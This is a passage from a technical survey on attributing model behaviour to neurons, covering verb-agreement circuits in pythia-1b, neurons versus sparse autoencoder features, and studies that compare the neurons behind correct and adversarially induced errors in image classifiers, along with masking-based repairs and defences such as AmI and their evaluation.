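It seems reasonable to name individual neurons only as far down the list as the methods agree, and to treat a longer list as a set that works together. In pythia-1b, the methods stop agreeing somewhere between 50 and 1,024 neurons. The researchers pruned their candidates to 18 neurons and one attention head, with 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 under RelP with either gradient setting and under integrated gradients. Five of them opposed the correct verb, so a ranking that kept only positive scores would have missed them. Ablating those five increased the model's preference for the correct verb by about 25%.

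A cutoff of 50 wouldn't suit every model. Early in training, when pythia-1b had just learned agreement, about 555 neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both measures, and the top 16 supplied only 11% to 18% of what the full list added. By the end of training, about 31 neurons were enough. Yao and colleagues also examined ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m with different random starting points. In all but two, whose training had been unstable, the number needed at the end ranged from 6 to 58. Anyone applying RelP to a new model should therefore compute the overlap at several list lengths instead of adopting a cutoff from another study.

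A circuit can also cover only part of a task. The 18 neurons and the head worked on other sentence types and on sentences from Wikipedia (73% necessity and 82% sufficiency). But sufficiency fell to 42% when the researchers put an adverb such as "often" before the verb, perhaps because other neurons determine the verb after an adverb.

### Neurons or learned features

A more basic objection is that neurons may be the wrong units. A network can represent a concept as a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron can take part in many patterns. For example, a plural subject might raise two neurons, n1 and n2, by 1 each, while the past tense raises n1 by 1 and lowers n2 by 1. The model then adds n1 and n2 to score plural verbs.

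| Sentence | n1 | n2 | Score | Credit for n1 | Credit for n2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plural and past tense | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The evidence for a plural verb is the same in both sentences, but n2 gets the credit in the first and n1 in the second. The scores are correct for the neurons, but they don't show that "plural" contributed 2 both times.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activations from them. Training keeps most features at 0 on any given input, with the aim that each feature stands for a single concept. RelP can score features in the same way as neurons.

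One argument for using features rather than neurons is that they give smaller circuits. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the agreement behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few features also did as much damage as ablating hundreds of neurons.

Arora and colleagues reply that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier studies treated the entries of the MLP's output as neurons, and the Pythia-70M experiment, which follows one of those studies, probably did the same. Arora and colleagues instead used MLP activations, and applied RelP to Llama 3.1 8B. Their circuits of neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits of features. The results for pythia-1b, a model from the same family as Pythia-70M, support this reply, since about 31 neurons at the subject were enough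 to reach 50%. The two Pythia experiments also differ in model size and measures, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole gap.

They also point to problems with the features themselves. An autoencoder doesn't rebuild the activations exactly, leaving an error that has no interpretation but can still matter. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. One concept can split into several features, or one feature can absorb part of another. Researchers also have to train an autoencoder for each layer, so it would take a lot of compute to follow a model through training as Yao and colleagues did.

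This is a good argument for trying neurons first, but it shows only that neuron circuits can be small, not that each neuron stands for one concept. The layer-19 neuron that appeared at three positions has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive ones on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

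Later work leans toward neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sparse neuron computation in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP's computation, and the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many of their features "neurons in disguise". If that is right, researchers who study neurons and those who study features are sometimes describing the same units.

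The objection still holds outside the MLP. The main attention head in the pythia-1b circuit has 256 outputs, and Yao and colleagues used a trained search to find one direction across them that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. Replacing the head's output along that direction with its mean removed 71% of the preference for the right verb, while replacing the whole output removed 67%. Replacing everything except that direction removed none of the preference. The head therefore represents singular and plural as one pattern across its outputs, and ranking the outputs one by one would break up that pattern.

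## Comparing the neurons behind correct decisions and adversarial errors

Any of the scoring methods can rank neurons for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. Comparing the two rankings for the same network shows whether an adversarial attack works through the neurons behind correct decisions or through others. Switching off the error neurons could protect the network with little harm to correct decisions if the two groups were separate, but it would also damage those decisions if the groups overlap.

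### Making the two lists

1. Collect inputs that the network classifies correctly, attack each one, and keep the pairs in which the attack succeeds.
2. On the clean inputs, score the neurons for the right class. The top k are the task neurons.
3. On the adversarial inputs, score the neurons for the wrong class. The top k are the error neurons.
4. Count the neurons on both lists and compare the number with chance.
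5. Add random noise of the same size as the attack to the clean inputs, and record how the same neurons respond.

An attack produces an error to explain only if it succeeds, and attacks can fail often. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in repeated small steps that raise the network's loss (its measure of error) while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. A ResNet-18 had classified 8,200 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the attack changed its answer on all 8,200. On a larger set of scene photographs, the attack succeeded on only 12,298 of about 19,700.

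Two random lists of k neurons from a layer of N share k²/N neurons on average. For lists of 20 from a layer of 512 filters, that is about 0.8. But if only 100 filters are usually active, both lists come from those 100, and the chance level rises to 4. Neurons that matter for every class also raise the overlap, so the overlap between the task lists of two unrelated classes is a useful second baseline.

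The overlap count also needs an upper benchmark, because scores vary between batches of inputs. One way to get it is to split the clean inputs in half and make a list of neurons from each half. If the two lists share only 12 of 20 neurons, an overlap of 11 between task and error neurons is about as high as can be expected.

The noise control identifies neurons that are merely unstable. An easy way to match the noise to a PGD attack is to keep the size of each pixel's change and choose its sign at random, so that the noise has the same size as the attack but not its direction.

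### Three measures and two attacks

Let x be a clean input, x′ its adversarial version, and u a neuron's activation. There are three main ways to score an error neuron:

- **Change in activation**, or sensitivity: |u(x′) − u(x)|.
- **Attribution to the wrong class**: the neuron's score on x′, measured against zero or a neutral reference such as a blank photograph.
- **Attribution of the change**: the neuron's score on x′ with x as the reference, for example from DeepLIFT.

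The cat network shows how much the choice matters. It computes c = ReLU(1 − a1 − a2) and s = 1 − c − 2·a3, and classifies a photograph as "cat" if s is above 0. On the clean photograph, a1 = a2 = 1 and a3 = 0, so s = 1. The task neurons are the ear neurons, a1 and a2, each scoring 0.5 against the blank photograph.

Suppose a "beak attack" barely changes the ear activations but activates the beak detector, so that a1 = a2 = 0.9 and a3 = 0.8. The sum a1 + a2 is still greater than 1, so c stays at 0 and s = 1 − 0 − 1.6 = −0.6. The score has changed by −1.6, and all of that change is due to a3.

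A "mixed attack" weakens the ears and adds a fainter beak, so that a1 = a2 = 0.2 and a3 = 0.3. Then c = 0.6 and s = 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, a change of −1.2. The beak contributes −0.6 of this change. The other −0.6 comes through c, whose input rises by 1.6 while its output rises by 0.6. DeepLIFT's multiplier is therefore 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375, and each ear's fall of 0.8 contributes −0.3.

In the table, both attribution measures divide the cat score, so a negative number means that the neuron pushed toward the error.

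| Measure | Beak attack: each ear | Beak attack: beak | Mixed attack: each ear | Mixed attack: beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in activation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Attribution, blank reference | 0.5 | −1.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Attribution of the change, clean reference | 0 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

By the measure in the last row, the task neurons play no part in the error under the beak attack but carry half of the change under the mixed attack. Both attacks fool the same network, so the overlap has to be measured for each attack.

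Ranking neurons by change in activation is misleading for the mixed attack. It puts the ears well above the beak, although each ear accounts for only half as much of the change in the output. It also ignores whether activations rise or fall. Suppose random noise raised one ear to 1.8, lowered the other to 0.2 and raised the beak to 0.3. Every neuron would change by as much as it does in the mixed attack, but the ears would still add up to 2, c would stay at 0 and s would be 0.4, so the network would still output "cat".

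The blank reference has a different weakness. Under the mixed attack, it gives each ear a positive score of 0.2, because a faint ear still raises the cat score a little. Each ear scored 0.5 on the clean photograph, and the loss of 0.3 is part of the error, but a measure applied only to the adversarial input can't detect it.

In the last hidden layer, this weakness can decide the result in advance. Suppose the output is the right class's score minus the wrong class's score, and the reference is zero. A neuron then contributes

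u · (w_right − w_wrong)

where w_right and w_wrong are its weights to the two classes. After a ReLU, u is never negative, so a neuron that favours the right class on the clean image can't favour the wrong class on the attacked one. The two lists would never overlap, whatever the attack did. With the clean input as the reference, the contribution to the change is

[u(x′) − u(x)] · (w_right − w_wrong)

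This becomes negative when a task neuron's activation falls, so the measure can detect an attack that works by weakening task neurons. It seems the best of the three for comparing the two versions of one image.

### The same image or the same class

Suppose an attack makes a network classify a photograph of a cat as "dog". Two comparisons are useful. The same-image comparison compares the list of neurons for "cat" on the clean photograph with the list for "dog" on the attacked one, which shows whether the attack acts on the neurons behind the original decision. The same-class comparison uses the lists for "dog" on clean photographs of dogs and on attacked photographs of cats, and shows whether the attack uses the neurons that normally identify dogs.

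Li and colleagues ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18 by activation times weight. Two filters that respond to wheels stood out when attacks made the network mistake planes for cars or cars for planes.

| Image | Network's answer | Filter 476 | Filter 214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean plane | Plane | Active | Inactive |
| Attacked plane | Car | Inactive | Active |
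| Clean car | Car | Inactive | Active |
| Attacked car | Plane | Active | Inactive |

For the attacked plane, one same-image list contains only filter 476 and the other only filter 214, so they don't overlap. For "car", both same-class lists contain only filter 214, so they overlap completely. Pooled over both classes, the task neurons and the error neurons are the same two filters.

This is a case study in which Li and colleagues picked image pairs with large shifts in the network's prediction and examined the filters at the two ends of the ranking. The ranking compares typical values for the two classes, so swapping the classes reverses it more or less automatically. That reversal is less informative than the filters switching on and off in the attacked images themselves, including several further examples of each kind.

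A list of whole filters can miss a change in where a filter responds. Another of their filters, filter 403, contributed about as much to the output before and after an attack that made the network label a cat as a dog, so it would not stand out in a measure based on its total contribution. But it responded to the cat's face in the clean photograph and to the cat's feet in the attacked one. When attacks made the network label dogs as cats, the filter's response moved from the feet to the face. Scoring each position of the feature map separately would reveal the shift.

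An attack could also use neurons that normally aren't involved in recognizing either class. Li and colleagues describe Bluff, a tool from 2020 that sorts neurons into four groups: active only for the original class, only for the wrong class, for both, or only for attacked images. Neurons in the last group would be the best candidates for removal, since correct decisions for those two classes don't appear to use them. A related tool, AEVis, traces the paths of a clean image and its attacked version through the network to find where they separate and merge. Li and colleagues caution that both tools extract these paths through a complicated, partly random process, which can make the results unstable.

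### Evidence that attacks borrow neurons

Systematic evidence is limited. The five studies discussed here date from 2017 to 2023 and use image classifiers, mostly small ones, so their results may not carry over to vision transformers or to today's larger models. Only Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, look for neurons that appear on both a list of task neurons and a list of error neurons. Li and colleagues follow individual filters, and Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, examine which images activate a neuron most strongly. Of the other two studies, *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* compares two measures of error neurons, and Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement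 Surfeited Turns to Errors*, compare attacks with one another.

Granda and colleagues made the same-class comparison. They described each image by one number per filter, which measures how strongly the filter responded. Then they fitted a linear model that predicts the class from these numbers:

minimize ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², with Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ| ≤ μ for each class j

X holds the filter responses, L the class labels and W the model's weights. The limit μ forces most weights to zero, and the filters with nonzero weights count as relevant to the class. For each class, the researchers listed the relevant filters for clean images of that class and for images that an attack had caused the network to misclassify as that class. In a DenseNet with 3,272 filters, trained on CIFAR-10, the two lists shared 20 to 40 filters per class.

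They don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, but two random lists would each have to contain about 256 filters to share 20 on average, and about 362 to share 40. At the strictest of the three settings they tested, the method selected at most about 29 filters for a class, or 0.9% of the total. Looser settings select more, but the overlap is probably still well above chance.

The method measures a filter's association with the label, not its contribution to the output, so it could select a filter that has no effect on the decision. It can also miss real overlap between the lists because, like NeuCEPT, it may select only one of two neurons that always respond alike, and it could pick a different one for each list.

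Granda and colleagues then trained a detector to tell clean images from attacked ones, using only the selected filters and the network's predicted class. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the strictest setting, where guessing would get 50%. FGSM is similar to PGD but takes only one step, JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount, and C&W searches for a very small change that still causes a misclassification.

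| Filters used | FGSM | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 95.4% | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| On the clean list | 95.3% | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| On one list but not the other | 91.5% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

The detector's results don't support the idea that the shared filters have a special role. If attacks acted mainly through these filters, they should be much better than the unshared filters at revealing an attack. They are only slightly better for FGSM and hardly better for the other attacks. Without the predicted class, the unshared filters were more accurate for JSMA (93.2% against 86.4%) and C&W (88.0% against 72.1%). The results do show that an attacked image activates the shared filters differently from a real member of the class.

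Dong and colleagues found signs of the same borrowing on a larger scale. They attacked 50,000 ImageNet photographs ten times each, targeting the ten classes to which the networks assigned the lowest probabilities. They designed the attack to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at once. For each neuron, they then collected the 1% of real images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

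One neuron in a late layer of VGG-16 responded to the heads of birds in real photographs. In the adversarial images, it responded to many different objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. It didn't respond to adversarial images that contained birds.

To test this for all neurons in the convolutional layers, they compared the mix of classes among a neuron's top real images, p, with the mix among its top adversarial images, q:

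similarity = pᵀCq / √(pᵀCp · qᵀCq)

The matrix C scores the similarity of two classes as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Identical classes score 1, and related classes score less. Two kinds of cat at a distance of 2 score 0.14, while a Persian cat and a wolfhound at a distance of 4 score 0.0003. The researchers computed the similarity between each neuron's top real and adversarial images twice, using either the original classes of the adversarial images or the attack's target classes. The more specific a neuron was to certain classes, the less the original classes of its top adversarial images matched the classes of its top real images, and the more the target classes did.

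Dong and colleagues conclude that such neurons don't truly detect objects. Their result also suggests that attacks activate the wrong class's usual neurons. Some of this overlap is unavoidable near the output. The weights into the wrong class's score are fixed, so an attack can raise that score only by strengthening neurons that support the class or weakening neurons that oppose it. An attack aimed at "bird" could use supporting neurons that real birds rarely activate, but the study indicates that attacks often use the ones real birds usually activate. Because the test looks only at the images that activate a neuron most, it doesn't show how many attacks aimed at "bird" use the bird neurons.

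Attacks seem to activate many of the wrong class's neurons without reproducing that class's normal pattern. In the last convolutional layer, the average distance from an attacked image to real images of the target class was 73% to 80% of the usual distance between the two classes, depending on the network. An unaffected image would be at about 100%. A test for unusual activations also distinguished attacked images from real ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.93 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This is consistent with the detector of Granda and colleagues.

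Dong and colleagues also traced individual predictions back to neurons, after retraining the networks on adversarial images. They scored each neuron's influence by removing it and squaring the change in the output. When an attack caused a bulbul, a songbird, to be classified as a "moving van", the most influential neurons included one for birds. They explain that removing a neuron for the true object changes the output a lot, as does removing one that supports the error. Squaring removes the sign of the change, so an overlap based on these scores would count neurons that worked against the error as error neurons.

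### Neurons that change most under attack

The 2019 neuron-sensitivity study covers only attacked inputs. It defines a filter's sensitivity as the average absolute change in its activation between clean and attacked images, taken over all positions and image pairs. It compares this with the filter's importance to the wrong class, defined as its activation on the attacked image times its weight to that class. The study used PGD to push images toward each class in turn and measured both quantities in the layer just before the output.

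In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between sensitivity and importance averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, it was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes. The correlation is moderate, and part of it comes from how the measures are defined, because both use the activation on the attacked image. For example, a filter whose activation rises from 0 to 5 has a sensitivity of 5 and an importance of 5 times its weight. Filters that behave like the cat's ears in the mixed attack change a lot but contribute little to the wrong class's score, which may be why the correlation isn't higher.

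The study also compares the 20 most sensitive filters with the 20 most important ones, and reports an average similarity of 0.554 on CIFAR-10. The formula is

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (combined length of the lists)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one filter. Twenty replacements can turn any list of 20 into any other, so the formula can't give less than 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. Yet the lowest reported value is 0.46. The researchers may have counted a replacement as two edits, as some software does. In that case, 0.554 means that about 11 of the 20 filters appear on both lists in the same order, far more than chance. Under the formula as printed, the lists would have very little in common.

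The researchers compared the most sensitive filters for ten target classes and found that they were similar in the early layers but differed much more in the later ones. They suggest that attacks exploit weaknesses common to all the classes in the early layers, which detect edges and textures, and class-specific weaknesses in the later layers. Searching for error neurons only in the early layers would therefore reveal little about why the network chose one wrong class over another.

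However, early filters may react to any disturbance. The study includes random noise, but doesn't match its size to the attack's. Under attack, the average change relative to a filter's normal activation grew from layer to layer. Under noise, it peaked at the third layer, dropped, and then grew again. A difference in size alone probably wouldn't produce that early peak, so high sensitivity in the first few layers is weak evidence that their filters are linked to attacks in particular.

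The relative change can rise across a ReLU even when the actual change gets smaller, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, which shrinks the normal activation in the denominator. Under a mild attack, the relative change was 1.48 before the last ReLU in VGG-16 and 11.11 after it. The researchers take this to mean that ReLUs amplify the error, which is doubtful because a ReLU can never increase the distance between two activations.

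None of these measurements shows whether the sensitive filters are also task neurons. The study's only evidence on this is that damping the filters lowered accuracy on clean images too.

### Whether different attacks use the same neurons

An overlap found with one attack may not hold for another. Jin and colleagues tested this as part of DeepSensor, a tool that creates images to expose a network's errors. They score each neuron by its Shapley value, where the payoff is the change in the network's loss under a small perturbation. The score therefore measures the neuron's contribution to that change, but it doesn't show which wrong class the neuron supports.

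They took 100 adversarial images each from PGD, JSMA and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. For each attack, they listed the ten highest-scoring neurons. They report that some neurons recur but that different attacks generally exploit different neurons. The networks they discuss include LeNet-5, with 268 neurons, and a VGG16 with 12,426. Two random lists of ten would share an average of 0.37 neurons in LeNet-5 and 0.008 in VGG16, so even two or three shared neurons would be a substantial overlap.

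The description of the results also seems inconsistent. Jin and colleagues write that the top ten neurons for DeepSensor's own images cover almost all of the top ten for each of the three attacks. That is possible only if the three attacks' lists are nearly identical, in which case the attacks would not be exploiting different neurons.

A list of ten is probably too short to settle the matter. In one example, an image that DeepSensor generated for VGG16 brought 37% of the network's neurons (about 4,600) above the threshold for a high score. The scores must also be approximate, because even LeNet-5 has too many neurons to compute Shapley values exactly. When thousands of neurons have high but imprecise scores, small errors can change which ten rank highest. Two batches of images from the same attack might then produce lists that differ as much as the lists from two different attacks.

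## Testing the link by masking neurons and repairing networks

A neuron can be on both the task list and the error list without causing any errors. It may be active on nearly every input, or only react to an attack that works through other neurons. Similarly, the correlation between a filter's sensitivity to attack and its importance to the wrong class doesn't establish that the filter causes the error.

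Researchers can test for cause more directly by changing the suspected neurons, running the network again, and measuring accuracy on clean and adversarial inputs separately. They can mask (ablate) the neurons, or restore them by copying their activations on the clean image into the run on the attacked one. Restoring is only a research tool, because nobody has the clean original when a network is in use. Masking can also serve as a repair.

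### Four possible outcomes

| Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on adversarial inputs | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Rises | The attack needs these neurons, and correct decisions don't |
| Falls | Rises | Both the attack and correct decisions need them |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither needs them, or other neurons back them up |
| Falls | Unchanged or falls | Correct decisions need them, and the attack either bypasses or weakens them |

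The cat network computes c = ReLU(1 − a1 − a2) and s = 1 − c − 2·a3, and outputs "cat" if s is above 0. The next table gives s for the clean photograph and for the two attacks from the previous section. The beak attack sets a1, a2 and a3 to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the mixed attack sets them to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Intervention | Clean | Beak attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
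| Mask the beak neuron (set it to 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Mask both ear neurons | 0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Restore both ear neurons to 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Masking the ears destroys the clean decision and doesn't correct either error. The ears still play a part in the mixed attack, which works partly by weakening them, so restoring them corrects the error. Masking can undo an attack that switches neurons on, but not one that switches them off, so studies that only mask neurons can miss part of the role of task neurons in errors.

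Masking the beak also corrects the mixed attack, although the beak accounts for only half of the change. A successful repair therefore shows that the error depended on those neurons, but they may account for only part of it.

A test of clean accuracy has to include every class. Masking the beak neuron does no harm on the cat photograph, but it would raise the score of an owl with ear-like tufts (a1 = a2 = a3 = 1) from s = −1 to s = 1, and the network would misclassify the owl as a cat.

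Comparison with random masks is also necessary. Some attacks stop soon after the network's answer changes, which leaves the image just past the boundary between two classes, so masking almost any neurons might restore the original answer.

Testing the masked network on adversarial images made before the masking shows whether the errors they caused depended on the masked neurons. This test can't establish that the repaired network is safe, because an attacker can make new images for it.

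Recent work on language models uses interventions to choose the neurons as well. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) ranks MLP neurons by integrated gradients on 200 prompts per type of risk. The ranking doesn't determine how many neurons to select, so the study changes the activations of the top neurons in the direction given by the sign of each attribution and uses the effect to set the cutoff.

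### Masking one filter at a time

Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, masked every filter of four ImageNet networks, one at a time, to look for single points of failure, which engineers also look for in car software. They tested two classes, "street sign" and "mountain bike", using 150 images of each for which the network's confidence in the right class was above 0.8.

They scored each filter's criticality by setting its weights to zero. If the answer stayed right, the score was the drop in confidence, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.2. If the answer became wrong, the score was 1 / (1 − p), capped at 2, where p is the confidence in the wrong class, so a confidence of 0.3 gives about 1.43.

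Masking a single filter could cause a misclassification in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, whereas VGG16 and ResNet50V2 hardly depended on any single filter. The most critical filters were mainly in early projection layers, which compress many channels into a few, so each remaining filter carries a lot of information.

Diviš and Hrúz then made adversarial versions of the images and masked the most critical filters again. This generally didn't restore the right answers, so the attacks probably don't work only through these filters. In VGG16, accuracy on the adversarial images barely changed. Masking a few filters in the projection layers of MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 did raise it, and they suggest that masking such filters for an occasional video frame could help a car detect an attack.

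These few filters fit the second outcome, because clean decisions depend on them too. VGG16 fits the third, perhaps because its filters have backups.

The experiment also tests only one direction of the link. It checks whether attacks depend on the filters that matter most on clean images. A filter that matters only under attack would have low criticality, so it would not be tested.

The positive results also need confirmation. The attack stopped once it reached a confidence of 0.5, or after 20 steps, so some images may have been easy to push back. Picking the best few of up to 100 filters also favours filters that did well by chance, and the study reports no test of them on new images.

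### Removing the filters that help an attacker

Ghorbani and Zou started from the errors instead. They computed Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 with this payoff:

V = attacker's success rate − accuracy on clean images

The attack used 30 steps of PGD and could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the full range. It succeeded only if the network gave a specific wrong answer, which the researchers chose at random for each image. A filter with a high value therefore contributes more to the attack's success than to correct decisions.

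| Filters removed | Attacker's success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | 74% |
| Top 16 by Shapley value | 0.1% | 67% |
| Top 20 by conductance | About the same | 53.2% |

Removing fewer than one filter in a thousand stopped the original attack almost completely. Its success rate fell to 0.1%, which is what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give, so the attack hardly steered images toward the chosen class anymore. Attacked images could still get other wrong labels, but the researchers report that the network classified a large portion of them correctly.

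Clean accuracy fell moderately, far less than it did after removing the 20 filters that mattered most for accuracy, so this is a mild form of the second outcome. Shapley values may have preserved clean accuracy better than conductance partly because V lowers the score of any filter that correct decisions need.

The rank correlation between these values and the earlier Shapley values for accuracy was only 0.3. Ghorbani and Zou take this to mean that the filters interact differently on attacked images. However, the payoff itself lowers the correlation. Shapley values are additive, so a filter's value for V equals its value for the attacker's success minus its value for clean accuracy. Adding the accuracy value back recovers the value for the attacker's success and makes the two rankings more alike.

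How much more alike they are depends on the spread of the values, which the study doesn't report. If both sets of values were equally spread out, a correlation of 0.3 would imply a correlation of about 0.81 between a filter's value to the attacker and its value for accuracy. If the values for V were twice as spread out, the implied correlation would be about 0.64. Both figures treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one. A correlation this strong would make sense, because an attacker can only steer a network toward "zebra" if the filters that detect zebras work. The filters behind correct decisions and those behind errors may therefore overlap much more than the reported figure suggests.

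Ghorbani and Zou concede that an attacker who knows which filters were removed can still fool the repaired network. So the 16 filters were necessary for the original adversarial images to work, but a new attack can work through other filters. Ghorbani and Zou also don't report how well the original attack worked with 16 random filters removed, which would show how fragile those images were to begin with.

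A further test used adversarial images made on other networks, as an attacker without access to the target would have to do. The success rate of these attacks fell by 37% on average, though many must still have succeeded. This is better evidence of a general gain, since the researchers had not chosen the filters with those images in mind.

The same method also worked well on errors not caused by an attacker. The SqueezeNet gender classifier correctly classified only 54.7% of the Black women in PPB, a set of photographs balanced by gender and skin colour. Ghorbani and Zou used half of PPB to find the filters that lowered accuracy, removed them, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy over the four groups rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original kind of photograph dropped only a little. This result is easier to trust than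 the one on attacks because faces don't change in response to a repair, as attacks can.

### Keeping only one class's neurons

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, based a defence on the idea that attacks exploit another class's neurons. They ranked the channels near the end of the network by their importance to each class, then measured how a 50-step PGD attack changed the activations of the top-ranked channels. The table gives the average change for five networks trained on CIFAR-10.

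| Neurons important to | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The true class | −33.3% | −48.3% |
| The wrong class that the network chose | +32.6% | – |
| Other classes | +0.2% | −4.5% |
| No class | −0.2% | −11.7% |

The researchers describe this as a shift of activation from the true class's neurons to those of the predicted class. The second row seems more informative than the first. In three of the five networks, activation in the true class's neurons fell by more when the attack failed, so this fall alone doesn't explain why attacks succeed. Activation in the predicted class's neurons rose in all five networks, by 16% to 57%. Some of this rise is unavoidable because the neurons are so close to the output.

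The defence tries to block that rise in four steps:

1. Rank the neurons of one late layer for each class, once, before using the network.
2. Add random noise to the input and run the network to get a provisional class.
3. Run the network again on the input without the noise, but keep only the top neurons for the provisional class (50 of the layer's 512 or 640 on CIFAR-10) and set the rest close to zero.
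4. Take the answer from the second run.

One ranking method ablates one neuron at a time and records the average drop in the class score, which takes 28 minutes for 512 neurons. The other takes two minutes and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find neurons that respond to pictures that match the class's name. The defence roughly doubles the time per input.

The next table gives results for one CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-34-10. AutoAttack is a standard series of attacks, here applied to the defended network. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all nine attacks on it. Six of these attacks use images made by attacking the undefended network, because an image that fools that network is likely to produce a wrong provisional class.

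| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| Noise, no mask | 84.9% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| Noise, 50 random neurons per class | 85.3% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Mask by drop in score, no noise | 85.3% | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Mask by drop in score, with noise | 85.2% | 59.6% | 57.9% |

Unlike the two earlier studies, this one also tested random masks. They brought no improvement, so the choice of neurons matters. They also did not hurt performance on clean images, which suggests that this layer is highly redundant.

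Masking without noise appears to gain 2.4 points under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under the nine attacks. If the provisional class is wrong, the defence keeps the neurons that support the error and removes those that could correct it. Noise presumably helps by sometimes changing a borderline image's provisional class back to the right one.

Across all the networks tested, the gain against the nine attacks was 0.9 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 to 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 to 0.9 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it fell by up to 1.6 points with the CLIP ranking, but not with the slower ranking.

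These networks had already been trained on adversarial examples, which gave them most of their robustness. In the table, the nine attacks lower the undefended network's accuracy by 29 points, and the defence recovers about 1.8 of them. Masking therefore adds modestly to the robustness of networks trained on adversarial examples, and the study doesn't show that it could protect a network trained without them.

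The mask often fails to remove the wrong class's neurons, so the small gain doesn't show that they matter little to the errors. Using the true class to choose the mask would avoid this problem, but it would also supply the answer, since a network with only its "cat" neurons left may output "cat" for anything. To separate this effect from the effect of removing the wrong class's neurons, one could apply the "cat" mask to clean pictures of dogs and count how many the network labels as cats.

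### Attackers who adapt

In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows about a defence searches for images that defeat both the network and the defence. A defence that stops only existing attacks may do so for a trivial reason. The best-known neuron-based defence of this kind is a detector for face recognition.

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, started from the hypothesis that correct decisions rely on features people recognize, such as eyes and noses, while adversarial errors rely on neurons that mean nothing to people. This amounts to saying that task neurons and error neurons are different. To find the neurons for noses, for example, they looked for neurons that met two conditions:

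- They changed a lot when the researchers replaced a face's nose with other people's noses.
- They changed little when the researchers pasted the same nose onto other faces.

The detector, called AmI, runs the original network alongside a copy that amplifies these neurons and weakens the rest. If their predictions differ, it flags the image as adversarial. For each facial feature, *Attacks Meet Interpretability* lists fewer than 20 such neurons per layer, in layers of 64 to 4,096 neurons. The researchers reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial images from seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal images.

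*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) shows that AmI fails even against an attack that isn't designed to evade it. Carlini kept making adversarial images for the original network until the altered copy happened to give the same wrong answer. This always succeeded, with a median of 25 attempts, so AmI detected none of the final images. An attack designed to evade AmI should be faster.

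The result undermines the hypothesis as well as the detector. If errors depended on neurons that the altered copy suppresses, the copy should rarely make the same mistake. When two networks disagree about an attacked image, the reason may only be that the image was designed to fool one of them.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, partly defended the detector. They reproduced the 0% detection rate at AmI's default settings, but found that with stronger amplification AmI detected all the images they had made with Carlini's code. They also objected that Carlini counted only the attacks AmI missed and not its false alarms. This objection is weak, because an attacker needs only one image that gets through.

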